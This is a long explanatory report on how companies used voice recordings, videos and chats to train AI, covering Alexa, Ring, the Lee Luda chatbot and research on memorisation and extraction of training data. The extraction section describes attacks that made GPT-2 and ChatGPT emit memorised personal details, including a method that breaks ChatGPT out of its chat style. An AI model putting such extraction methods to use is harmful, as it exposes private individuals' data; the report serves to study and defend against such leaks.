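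The allegation about advertising remains unproven. Days after news of its settlement, Apple published *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), in which it said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles, made it available for advertising or sold it. It added that newer devices processed the audio of Siri requests locally unless the user chose to share it.

### Alexa and children's voices

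Amazon launched the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a smart speaker for children, in May 2018. In 2019 a group of advocacy organisations, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay, complained about it to the FTC, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. They had filmed a child asking the speaker to remember that she was allergic to walnuts. An adult then tried to delete everything the child had told it, but the speaker still mentioned the allergy when she asked what it remembered, Courthouse News reported. Amazon said the device complied with COPPA, the children's privacy law.

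On 31 May 2023 the Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf and filed an agreed settlement the same day. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders. It also alleges that Amazon saved the children's requests as both audio and text and by default kept them indefinitely, even if a child had not used the profile for years.

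Parents could ask Amazon to delete their children's voice recordings. Until mid-2019, according to the government, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcripts in other storage and continued using them to improve its products. On the parent's screen, both the play button and the text disappeared, suggesting that Amazon had deleted everything. The government charged that this broke COPPA's deletion rules.

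Recordings of children were valuable for training software to understand them, because children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults. Amazon could also easily sort its recordings for this purpose, since each child's profile contained a birth date.

Amazon said it kept the recordings indefinitely to respond to commands, let parents review old requests and improve speech recognition. The government replied that Alexa needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping it forever. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya considered the speech recognition argument the most important one for other companies. In a statement that two colleagues joined, Bedoya (2023) wrote that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law". He noted that the whole technology industry was gathering data for large language models at the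 time.

The complaint also covered adults. The government alleged that between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa users' voice recordings, and about half had no business need for that access. Amazon also failed to delete some location data from the Alexa app when users asked. It first noticed the problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and kept finding deletion errors until early 2022. Employees working to improve Alexa regularly used data from the storage that deletion requests did not reach.

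Amazon made one change before the lawsuit. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first formally demanded information, it began letting users have their recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months, but indefinite storage remained the default.

### What Amazon paid, and which models it could keep

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty under COPPA. Its annual revenue was more than $380 billion, according to the complaint, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue. A federal court approved the settlement in July 2023 (Schuster, 2023).

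The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to identify children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months. Amazon then has 90 days to delete the personal information collected from the child, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. It must also honour deletion requests in full, for both transcripts and audio, and may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models.

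The ban applies only to later training, so Amazon may continue to use any model it built before it processed a deletion. For example, if a parent asked for a recording to be deleted in 2018, but Amazon kept the transcript and trained a model on it in early 2019, Amazon can keep that model under the order's wording, even though it should have deleted the transcript before the training. Everalbum, by contrast, had to delete every model it had developed with its users' biometric data.

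The order also exempts adults' recordings and transcripts that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information. It therefore gives an adult who asks Amazon to delete everything no protection for recordings that Amazon has already separated from the account.

Amazon told Axios that it disagreed with the FTC's allegations and denied violating the law (*Amazon to pay over $30 million for Ring and Alexa privacy violations*). In the order, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it had already confirmed to Bloomberg in 2019 that it trained its software on a sample of customers' recordings.

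### Ring: private videos as training material

The FTC announced its case against Ring on the same day. Ring sells doorbells with cameras and, since 2016, indoor cameras, which customers often put in bedrooms and children's rooms. Amazon bought the company in 2018, and many of the alleged violations predate the purchase.

The FTC alleged that before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Some of them reviewed the videos for research and development, which included labelling people and objects to train algorithms. Like corrected transcripts in speech recognition, the labels give the training program the right answer for each example.

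This broad access also let staff watch recordings for their own reasons. Between June and August 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring eventually fired him. The FTC alleged that Ring had no technical means of detecting such behaviour and knew only of cases that people had reported.

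Before December 2017, Ring's customers agreed to terms that let the company use recordings for product improvement and development but did not mention that employees or contractors might watch them. Ring then added a description of this to its privacy policy and required customers to tick a box accepting the terms and the policy. The FTC later told businesses that this kind of consent was not enough. In early 2018, Ring limited its research and development to videos that people had posted publicly and recordings from employees, contractors, and their friends and family who had agreed in writing.

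The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) took effect on 16 June 2023. It required Ring to delete three kinds of material:

- within 30 days, all recordings from before March 2018 that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings that it had collected before March 2018;
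- within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from reviewing and annotating those recordings.

Unlike Everalbum, Ring can keep a model if deleting it is "technically infeasible", provided that its chief executive identifies the model and explains the reason in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order's definitions do not explain "technically infeasible". Deleting a file is easy, so Ring would most plausibly invoke the exception where other software depends on the model or its engineers have merged it into a larger system. This is most likely with older models that a company still uses.

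The order is stricter about new recordings. Ring's staff may review a customer's private videos only with the customer's express consent, apart from exceptions such as legal duties and preventing harm. Accepting general terms of use does not count as express consent. An independent assessor must examine Ring's privacy and security programme every two years for 20 years. Those assessments do not cover the deletion of models, for which the FTC relies on Ring's sworn statement.

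Ring also paid $5.8 million, which the FTC could use for refunds and which was not a fine. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling, the FTC would have had to bring an administrative case before asking a court for this money, but Ring agreed to pay without one.

Ring responded on its blog that it had "consistently taken steps to help protect customer privacy" since its founding. It added that it now restricted employees' access to stored videos and that employees could not view livestreams. The FTC had described limits on access that Ring introduced between 2017 and 2019, but its account of the earlier years contradicts Ring's claim of consistency. Because the case was settled, no court had to decide between the two versions.

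## The Lee Luda chatbot and the KakaoTalk messages, 2020 to 2026

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, sent people's private messages directly to strangers. Alexa and Siri recordings had reached strangers because companies gave them to reviewers. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built Lee Luda using chats from its apps that analysed couples' conversations, and the chatbot answered its users with sentences taken from those chats. South Korea's privacy regulator penalised the company in 2021, and a court awarded damages to users in 2025, a judgment Scatter Lab has appealed. The main facts are therefore official findings, whereas the FTC's settlements left similar charges undecided.

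### Apps that analysed couples' chats

KakaoTalk is South Korea's most popular messaging app. In 2016 Scatter Lab launched Science of Love, which analysed KakaoTalk chats to estimate how much affection two people felt for each other. Users exported a conversation with a partner, or with someone they hoped to date, and submitted it to the app. Scatter Lab's other app, Text At, also analysed KakaoTalk chats.

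Every chat contained two people's messages. The user had chosen to submit them, but the other person might never have heard of the app. Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* reports that Science of Love had 2.3 million downloads in South Korea. Scatter Lab had advertised that the app's 10 billion KakaoTalk messages powered its AI technology, but most of the people who had supplied the messages did not know they were being reused.

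Scatter Lab launched Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. More than 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. About 85% of its users were teenagers, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), later found that Scatter Lab had trained the bot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, an average of nearly 15,700 messages per user.

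### How Luda picked its replies

Most chatbots today, including ChatGPT, compose their replies. Luda picked each reply from a store of messages that real people had written. A chatbot of this kind usually works in four steps:

1. Engineers train a model to judge which reply fits a conversation. The training program gives it a few lines from a real chat, the reply that actually followed, and some replies from unrelated chats. It then adjusts the weights so that the real reply scores higher than the others. Scatter Lab used the 9.4 billion messages for this training.
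2. The engineers fill a store with possible replies. Scatter Lab's store held about 100 million messages from women in their twenties, which gave Luda the voice of a young woman.
3. When someone writes to the bot, the software quickly searches the store for sentences that might fit, and the model scores them against the conversation so far.
4. The bot sends one of the sentences with the highest scores, word for word.

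Suppose a user asks Luda what she is doing this evening, and the store contains the sentence "I'm going to Minji's, she's just moved to Mangwon-dong". A woman once sent it to her boyfriend in answer to the same question, so the model gives it a high score. Luda sends it, and a stranger learns which part of Seoul Minji lives in. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about Minji, because it only has to recognise that the sentence answers the question.

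A model that composes replies has no such store. It builds each reply a word or part of a word at a time from patterns in its weights. Asked the same question, it would probably produce an ordinary plan for the evening that nobody in particular had written. It can occasionally repeat a passage memorised from its training data, but Luda normally answered by repeating somebody's message.

The system's safety therefore depended on what Scatter Lab removed from the store. Luda could send a stranger any name or address that remained, and some questions made this more likely. If a user asked Luda where she lived, the best-fitting replies were sentences in which real women had said where they lived.

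Engineers can delete a sentence more easily from a store of sentences than from a model's weights. After they delete it from the store, the bot can no longer send it, but the trained model stays the same.

### What Scatter Lab left in the messages

Scatter Lab denied that Luda could leak personal data. The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) quotes the company's argument that the database consisted of "independent, separate sentences" and that its algorithms learned only patterns of dialogue. Splitting chats into single sentences hides who was talking to whom and what they had said before, but it doesn't remove names or addresses within a sentence. If the bot sends the stored sentences themselves, it can reveal those details regardless of what the algorithms learned.

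The company also said it had filtered the messages. According to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), it admitted that its filter had erased real names but missed some, depending on the context. Names are hard to filter in Korean because some given names are also everyday words. Haneul, for example, means "sky", so a filter has to use the rest of the sentence to tell whether it is a name.

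Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the company had removed "all the letters and numbers" from the database so that the chatbot could not reveal passwords, phone numbers or addresses (Chea, 2021, *Lee Lu-da 2.0*). He presumably meant Latin letters and digits, since removing Korean letters as well would have left no text. Such a filter would catch phone numbers, bank account numbers and email addresses, but not names and places written in Korean script.

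According to press reports, Luda's replies contained names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab's admission about its filter makes the reports about names credible. The claim about account numbers remains an allegation and is hard to reconcile with the filter the chief executive described. He also said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics".

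The PIPC's findings contradict much of the company's account. It found that Scatter Lab took no steps to delete or encrypt names, mobile numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion messages before training on them. The company may still have filtered the much smaller store of replies, as the chief executive described. But *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) reports that the PIPC also objected to the company sharing messages from that store without pseudonymising them.

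In October 2019, more than a year before Luda appeared, Scatter Lab posted AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They remained available until January 2021. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the PIPC found that the messages included 22 names without surnames, 34 locations, the users' gender, and whether they were writing to a friend or a romantic partner. Park adds that the locations were districts and neighbourhoods. A stranger could do little with a given name, but someone who knew the users might recognise them from the name, neighbourhood and relationship together. Anyone could also copy the whole file, whereas a Luda user saw only one sentence at a time.

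The file contained one name for every 65 messages. At that rate, the 100 million messages in the store of replies would have contained about 1.5 million names. The real number may have been much lower, because Scatter Lab may have filtered the store more strictly than the file.

### How users noticed, and the end of the first Luda

Users of Science of Love began protesting in early January 2021, after reading that their chats had trained Luda and hearing that real names and account details were appearing in its replies. On 10 January, Choi reported that Scatter Lab had apologised for not telling them specifically about the new use. The company maintained that it had removed identifying details from all the training data. It offered to delete the data of anyone who objected and planned to add a notice and a confirmation step to its apps.

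Luda was also drawing criticism for its remarks about minorities. In one screenshot, it told a user that it "really hates" lesbians. Some male users had also steered it into sexual conversations. Scatter Lab took it offline on 11 January, less than three weeks after the launch, and at first promised only to improve it. The company's statement that day dealt mainly with the offensive remarks, so the privacy complaints were not the only reason for the withdrawal, and perhaps not the main one.

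On 12 January the PIPC opened an investigation, and a user of Science of Love petitioned the president's office to make Scatter Lab delete all the personal data it held. Three days later the company announced that it would discard Luda's database and deep learning algorithms and build a new chatbot from scratch. It attributed the decision to users' anxiety and continued to deny any risk of a leak. It would delete the database and algorithms only after the investigation had ended.

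Some users did not want Scatter Lab to delete the database yet, because it was their evidence against the company. On 22 January 2021, The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* reported that around 400 people were suing the company and had asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to make it preserve the database. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* put the number of people suing at about 300.

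### Why "new service development" was not consent

The PIPC announced its decision on 28 April 2021. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the case as South Korea's first on whether using personal information as AI training data goes beyond the purpose for which a company collected it. The PIPC found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Jo lists in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*:

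- Scatter Lab did not properly inform users of Text At and Science of Love or obtain their clear consent.
- It collected personal information from children under 14 in the two apps without their guardians' consent.
- It processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent.
- It kept the personal information of people who had closed their accounts.
- It failed to delete, or store separately, the information of people who had not used the apps for over a year.
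- It collected children's information through Luda, again without their guardians' consent.
- It used KakaoTalk messages to train and run Luda, which went beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.
- It published messages on GitHub with details that could identify people.

The first five would have been violations even if the company had never built a chatbot.

Scatter Lab said in its defence that its users had agreed. The privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" among the purposes for which the company could use their information, and the company treated logging in as acceptance of the policy. In January, four civic groups had already argued that this consent could not be valid. As Choi reports in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, they pointed out that the Act requires separate consent for each item,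 whereas Science of Love used a single sentence saying that users agreed to the policy by logging in.

The PIPC rejected the defence because users could not reasonably have foreseen how their chats would be used. Someone who gives a dating app a chat and reads "new service development" might expect a new feature for couples, but not a chatbot for the general public. According to Park, the PIPC gave particular weight to the risk of exposure, and doubted that people had agreed to a new service that could reveal their conversations to others. It also found that the clause limited users' control over their information and could cause them harm they had no way to predict.

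Ever's privacy policy had a similarly vague clause, which the FTC did not charge as a violation. The Korean Act relies on consent to a stated purpose, so a vague clause can itself make the use illegal. Scatter Lab's clause may have been literally true, since Luda was a new service, but this did not help the company.

Park, a partner at a Korean law firm, says that once a company knows what it wants to build from old chats, it can hardly go back to every user for permission. Companies therefore ask in advance, but so broadly that the consent is invalid. They could instead remove personal details, but Park considers it practically impossible to find all of them in free text. He suggests that the law should not punish a company that misses some without intent or gross negligence. This protection would not have helped Scatter Lab with its training data if the PIPC was right that the company made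 no attempt to remove names, numbers and addresses.

Experts consulted by the PIPC disagreed about the case, and its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, spoke of "more intense debate than ever before". Some in the industry feared stricter rules. In January the head of Kakao Games had warned that the government might stifle a young industry with irrelevant regulation. A policy activist at the Korean Progressive Network, a digital rights group, told Kim that technology firms did not seem to have mishandled data intentionally, and blamed a lack of regulations and guidelines. The PIPC decided the case under the Act's existing rules on consent, children and deletion.

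The decision did not settle the position of the other people in the chats. A woman whose boyfriend submitted their chat to Science of Love, for example, was not shown a privacy policy or a login screen where she could refuse. Kim Borami, a lawyer, told Yonhap in January 2021 that Scatter Lab had not obtained consent to use a third person's information, which could be an invasion of privacy. Jo's list does not include a separate violation for this.

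### About 172 won per user

The PIPC ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. The total comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages trained Luda. It covered all eight violations, so the share for training on the messages was smaller.

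Part of the sum was for violations involving children. Scatter Lab had set no minimum age for its services. It collected information from 48,000 children under 14 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love (an app about romantic relationships) and 39,000 through Luda, up to about 207,000 children in all. After the decision, the company said it was restricting its services for children under 14 and would carry out the PIPC's corrective orders.

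Park's summary of the decision does not mention an order to destroy the models, though Scatter Lab had already promised to destroy them. By August 2021 the company was saying it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected for Luda. Chea's report of this does not mention the algorithms, although the company's promise in January had included them. The PIPC has since ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model for scoring customers, in a case about unlawful transfers of payment data. Alipay had built the model on personal information it had received without those customers' consent (PIPC, 2025).

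### The new Luda

In the August 2021 interview, Scatter Lab's chief executive described how the company was changing the way it handled data for a new version of Luda. He said it had rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users again for consent to collect and use their conversations. He also said that it removed identifying details more strictly than the government suggested and that outside experts regularly evaluated the process.

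The most important change was in how Luda answered. The company was training the new version to say only "completely new sentences" that were not in the database. The chief executive said the bot would learn the structure of a sentence and change the content. If the database contained "I'm still doing this", Luda might say "I'm working hard". Such a bot would no longer routinely send users' messages to strangers, although it could still repeat something it had memorised. The chief executive conceded that no amount of filtering would be enough if users could not accept it, and said this was the reason for the new design.

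Scatter Lab also wanted to stop Luda from making discriminatory remarks, which meant that people had to read more of the data. Three people would check whether the data was discriminatory, because the meaning of a sentence often depends on its context. Before the first launch, the company had compiled its list of banned words from a six-month trial with about 2,000 people. Some 820,000 people then talked to Luda and found many ways around the list.

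Scatter Lab released the new Luda in October 2022. The chief executive had described getting fresh consent from users of Science of Love, but he did not say whether the company would also ask the people they had been chatting with.

### The 2025 judgment and the appeal

The Seoul Eastern District Court decided the users' lawsuit on 12 June 2025, almost four and a half years after they sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion lines of chat from around 600,000 users without obtaining clear and meaningful consent. The PIPC had reached the same figures in 2021.

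Scatter Lab also argued that it had not needed consent because the Act exempts pseudonymised data used in scientific research. As IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* explains, pseudonymisation in South Korea is a condition that makes reusing the data lawful, whereas under the GDPR it is mainly a safeguard.

To rely on the exemption, Scatter Lab had to show both that it had pseudonymised the messages sufficiently and that training Luda was scientific research. The court rejected both arguments.

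The research argument matters more for other companies, because a developer can improve its filters but cannot easily turn a commercial chatbot into a research project. The argument had some support, since Park had written in 2021 that the exemption allowed companies to pseudonymise data to develop new services. If the judgment stands, a company that trains a commercial chatbot on customers' old messages will find it harder to rely on the exemption, even if its filter works well. Another court could still treat a company differently if it used pseudonymised messages only for an experiment and never released the result.

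The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won to each user it found entitled to compensation. The lowest award, about $73, is some 580 times the PIPC's penalty per user. Another South Korean court also awarded 100,000 won each to members of the shopping site Interpark after hackers stole the data of more than 10 million people in 2016, as Han reports in *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident, Court Orders "Compensate 100,000 Won Each"*. Scatter Lab, by contrast, had itself decided to use the messages.

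The total cost to Scatter Lab is still small, because the court's awards cover only the plaintiffs, who had signed up individually through a website for joint lawsuits. If all the roughly 400 people counted by The Korea Herald had received the highest award, the company would owe 160 million won, about one and a half times the PIPC's penalty. An award of 100,000 won to each of the 600,000 users would have come to 60 billion won.

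Scatter Lab appealed within about a month (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal in April 2026, so a higher court could change the awards or accept a defence that the district court rejected.

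## Whether trained models repeat what users entered

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compose their replies, whereas Lee Luda picked its replies from a store of real people's messages. Software faults can expose users' chats, as in March 2023, when a ChatGPT bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. But a model can repeat a customer's words from training only if training has left a copy of them in its weights. Computer scientists have found such memorisation in every family of language models they have tested closely. They have recovered public web pages from commercial models, and made-up personal details from models they had fine-tuned themselves. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of one of these chatbots repeating one customer's private chat to another because it was trained on that chat.

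### Planted strings and the exposure measure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the standard test in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They planted a random string in a model's training data, trained the model, and measured how strongly it favoured that string over strings they could have planted but did not. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text to predict the next character.

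A language model gives every possible text a probability, so the researchers could sort all one billion nine-digit numbers by how probable the model made them. The planted number came first. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. The position in this list is the string's rank, and a measure called exposure turns the rank into a score:

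exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

With a billion possible strings, the first term is about 29.9. The planted number ranked first, and log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure was 29.9 bits, the highest possible score. If training had left no trace, the number would typically have ranked near the middle of the list, at about 500 million, for an exposure of 1 bit. A rank of 1,000 would give 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs. That person would need one guess to find the planted number, compared with an average of 500 million without the model.

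A model can rank a string first and still not produce it unprompted. In this experiment the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so someone who typed the opening words and took the most likely digit each time would have missed it. People who search more thoroughly, or who already know part of the secret, can do better. When Carlini and colleagues planted a social security number instead, the model completed it once they supplied the first two to four digits.

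That model had only about 600,000 weights, far too few to store the whole text, yet it memorised this one sentence. Memorisation began early in training, long before the model reached its best accuracy, and the usual techniques for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely did not prevent it.

The same study tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the personal emails of millions of users. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, planted phrases of random words between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion word sequences. A phrase planted once left no measurable trace. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of all possible phrases. That is still far from extractable, because a phrase with three random words from a 20,000-word vocabulary has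 eight trillion possible versions, and nearly eight billion of them would rank ahead of the planted one. The researchers said that Google could remove even this trace by limiting how much the model learns from any small group of users and by adding noise during training.

The result is reassuring about rare phrases in a very large data set. It is less informative about phone or account numbers, because the planted phrases were made up of ordinary words, and other models in the study memorised random digits more readily than random words.

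### Web pages recovered from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Researchers have tested what released models memorised from real data by generating large amounts of text with them and searching it for copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. They selected 1,800 outputs that looked like copies and checked them with OpenAI's help. Of these, 604 matched the training data word for word, and 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all of which appeared in only one document in the training data. The researchers chose GPT-2 because its training pages were already public, so the test would not reveal anyone's secrets.

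ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) applied the older approach to the model then behind ChatGPT, and only 0.02% of the output consisted of long copied passages. The researchers then found a way to make the model abandon its usual chat style, and it reproduced training text about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They labelled 15,000 outputs for personal information and confirmed memorised details in 16.9%. Training the model to behave as a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing, and the method did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

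This test could not have identified a private chat. The researchers checked for copying by comparing outputs with nine terabytes of public web text, which would not normally include someone's conversation with ChatGPT. About 14% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details had no match. The model may have invented those details or copied them from a source the researchers did not have.

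### Fine-tuning on conversations

Customers' chats are especially useful for fine-tuning because they show what people ask and how an assistant should answer. A fine-tuning data set is much smaller than the web, so each conversation can influence the weights more.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, simulated a company fine-tuning a model on medical and legal chats. They took real questions from Reddit, gave the people who asked them invented names, addresses and birth dates, and extended each question into a longer conversation. In many of these conversations, the user asks for help with an email to a doctor. The chatbot's answer then contains the user's details, and in standard fine-tuning the answer is the part the model learns to reproduce.

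The researchers then played an attacker who knows only a person's name. They counted how often the correct email address or home city was among the attacker's 50 best guesses, before and after fine-tuning on the medical chats:

| Model | Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
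| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | City | 2.9% | 8.1% |

The "before" column is not zero because people's email addresses often contain their names and many people live in the same few cities. Only the difference between the columns comes from the chats. The attacker cannot tell which of the 50 guesses is right. When the attacker had five guesses, fine-tuning Gemini raised the success rate for email addresses only from 3.2% to 4.6%. Birth dates were almost impossible to recover.

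Some features of the experiment make leakage more likely than in a real service. The same invented people appear in several conversations, and the attacker can see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which ordinary chat apps do not display. Other results suggest that leakage could be higher elsewhere. Among Qwen models, the effect of fine-tuning on the recovery of email addresses grew with model size, from none at 3 billion weights to nearly 14 percentage points at 14 billion, with only five guesses. Attackers also did better if they had the conversation with its identifiers removed. They then named the city within 50 guesses 22.6% of the time, against 8.0% before fine-tuning. A pseudonymised chat can therefore help someone recover the details removed from it, if the company trained on the original.

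Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to produce names that appear only in users' messages and never in the answers. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge reports from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans, a task that doesn't require names. They gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted how many different names from the reports it produced. A model with one billion weights produced 3,974 before fine-tuning, by guessing common names, and 4,453 afterwards. But a model with eight billion weights went from 4,083 to 1,281, so fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to produce these names. The small model's increase is real but modest, and the test assumes that the attacker already has most of the report.

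### Testing whether a company used a particular text

Someone who suspects that a company trained on their chat may want to know whether the chat was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it. Researchers test for this with a method called membership inference. A model usually assigns slightly higher probability to text from its training data than to similar new text. The strongest tests estimate how large that difference should be by training many comparison models, some with the text and some without it, then check which group the model in question resembles.

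In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and one billion weights, to study tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. They scored the tests by AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen new text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

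Under normal training conditions, the membership test's best score was 0.699, and its score on the largest model was 0.553, barely better than chance. The test worked better when a model trained on the same texts more than once. On one small model, it scored 0.620 after one pass over the training data and 0.744 after two passes over half of that data. The researchers found no link between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so a failed membership test does not show that a text is safe from extraction.

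Tests that use less computing power because they skip the comparison models often do no better than guessing. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private details in language models, says it is contested whether such tests work at all on large models. Testing many texts together gives a stronger signal, and recent methods do this, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). A company or a group of plaintiffs with thousands of texts might therefore learn something that a single user could not. The test by Hayes and colleagues would require roughly 128 comparison models the size of ChatGPT's, which an individual cannot train. The AI company's own records therefore remain the only practical way to find out whether a user's text was in the training data.

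### Deduplication, filtering and differential privacy

A company can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate texts before training, because a model trains on repeated passages more often. *TRAP* cites two studies from 2022 in which this helped. But Nasr and colleagues found more copying in deduplicated models when they compared two pairs from the Pythia family. In the pair with 6.9 billion weights, copied passages made up 0.596% of the deduplicated model's output and 0.548% of the ordinary model's. In the pair with 1.4 billion weights, the figures were 0.578% and 0.453%. This is possibly because a smaller data set allows more passes over each text in the same amount of training. The hospital study by Szep and colleagues also found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often names came out. Deduplication takes little work and is probably worth doing, but it doesn't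 protect a phone number that appears in only one chat.

Filtering removes personal details, but how well it works depends heavily on the tool and the text. Furukawa and Oprea ran Presidio, a widely used filter from Microsoft, over their medical and legal chats. It found email addresses fairly easily, missed nearly half of the locations, and mistook some medicine doses for birth dates. Filtering also made the model worse at tasks that need personal details, such as editing an email or finding a nearby clinic. On these tasks, the model trained on filtered chats often inserted placeholder labels in its answers. It gave usable answers in 64.3% of the medical cases and 84.8% of the legal ones, compared with 100% for the model trained on unfiltered chats.

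Differential privacy changes the training step. Before the training program moves the weights, it caps the size of each example's gradient, so that no single message can push the weights far, and then adds random noise that blurs whatever influence is left. In return, the company gets a mathematical guarantee. For any set of possible trained models,

P(with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(without the message) + δ

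where P is the probability that training ends with a model in that set. The number ε (epsilon) states how much difference one message can make, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. With ε at 0, and ignoring δ, the message would make no difference at all. Szep and colleagues used values of ε between 2 and 8 and a δ of 0.00001. At 2, including the message can make a given outcome about 7.4 times as likely, and at 8 almost 3,000 times. The formal promise at the higher value is therefore weak, and researchers still have to test how much protection it gives in practice.

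In the hospital experiment, a model trained with differential privacy (ε = 6) produced no patient names in the strictest test, which counted only its single most likely answer. In a looser test that counted any name from the reports, differential privacy cut the number by more than 60%, the best result of the four methods compared. However, training became unstable and results varied widely between runs. Further training that taught the finished model to withhold names worked more consistently, but this mostly restricts what the model will produce. *The Secret Sharer* had already found that differential privacy was the only method that completely removed memorisation of planted strings, with some loss of accuracy. But *CTIGuardian* (2025), a paper on models fine-tuned for cyber security, notes that differential privacy still permits measurable leaks in practice.

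The guarantee also covers only one training example at a time. If a user mentions the same phone number in 50 conversations and the company treats each as a separate example, the number gets much weaker protection than the formula gives for a single example. A company can avoid this by treating everything from one user as a single example, but it must then add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee.

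### No verified case of a repeated private chat

As of early December 2026, no court, regulator, company or researcher has publicly confirmed that a chatbot which composes its own replies repeated another customer's private chat because it was trained on that chat. The experiments show that this could happen. They also suggest it would be rare for a detail that appears once among many millions of messages, and more likely if a company fine-tunes on a small set of unfiltered chats.

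A real case would be hard to verify. If a chatbot gave a stranger someone's name and phone number, the stranger could not tell whether the model had memorised them, copied them from a web page or made them up. The person concerned would probably never see the answer. Only the company could search its training data for them, and it has little reason to publish what it finds. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if outsiders could check.

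The closest cases are two disputes from 2026, both about ideas rather than repeated text. In September, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether the model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and, he wrote, "I did not get an answer".

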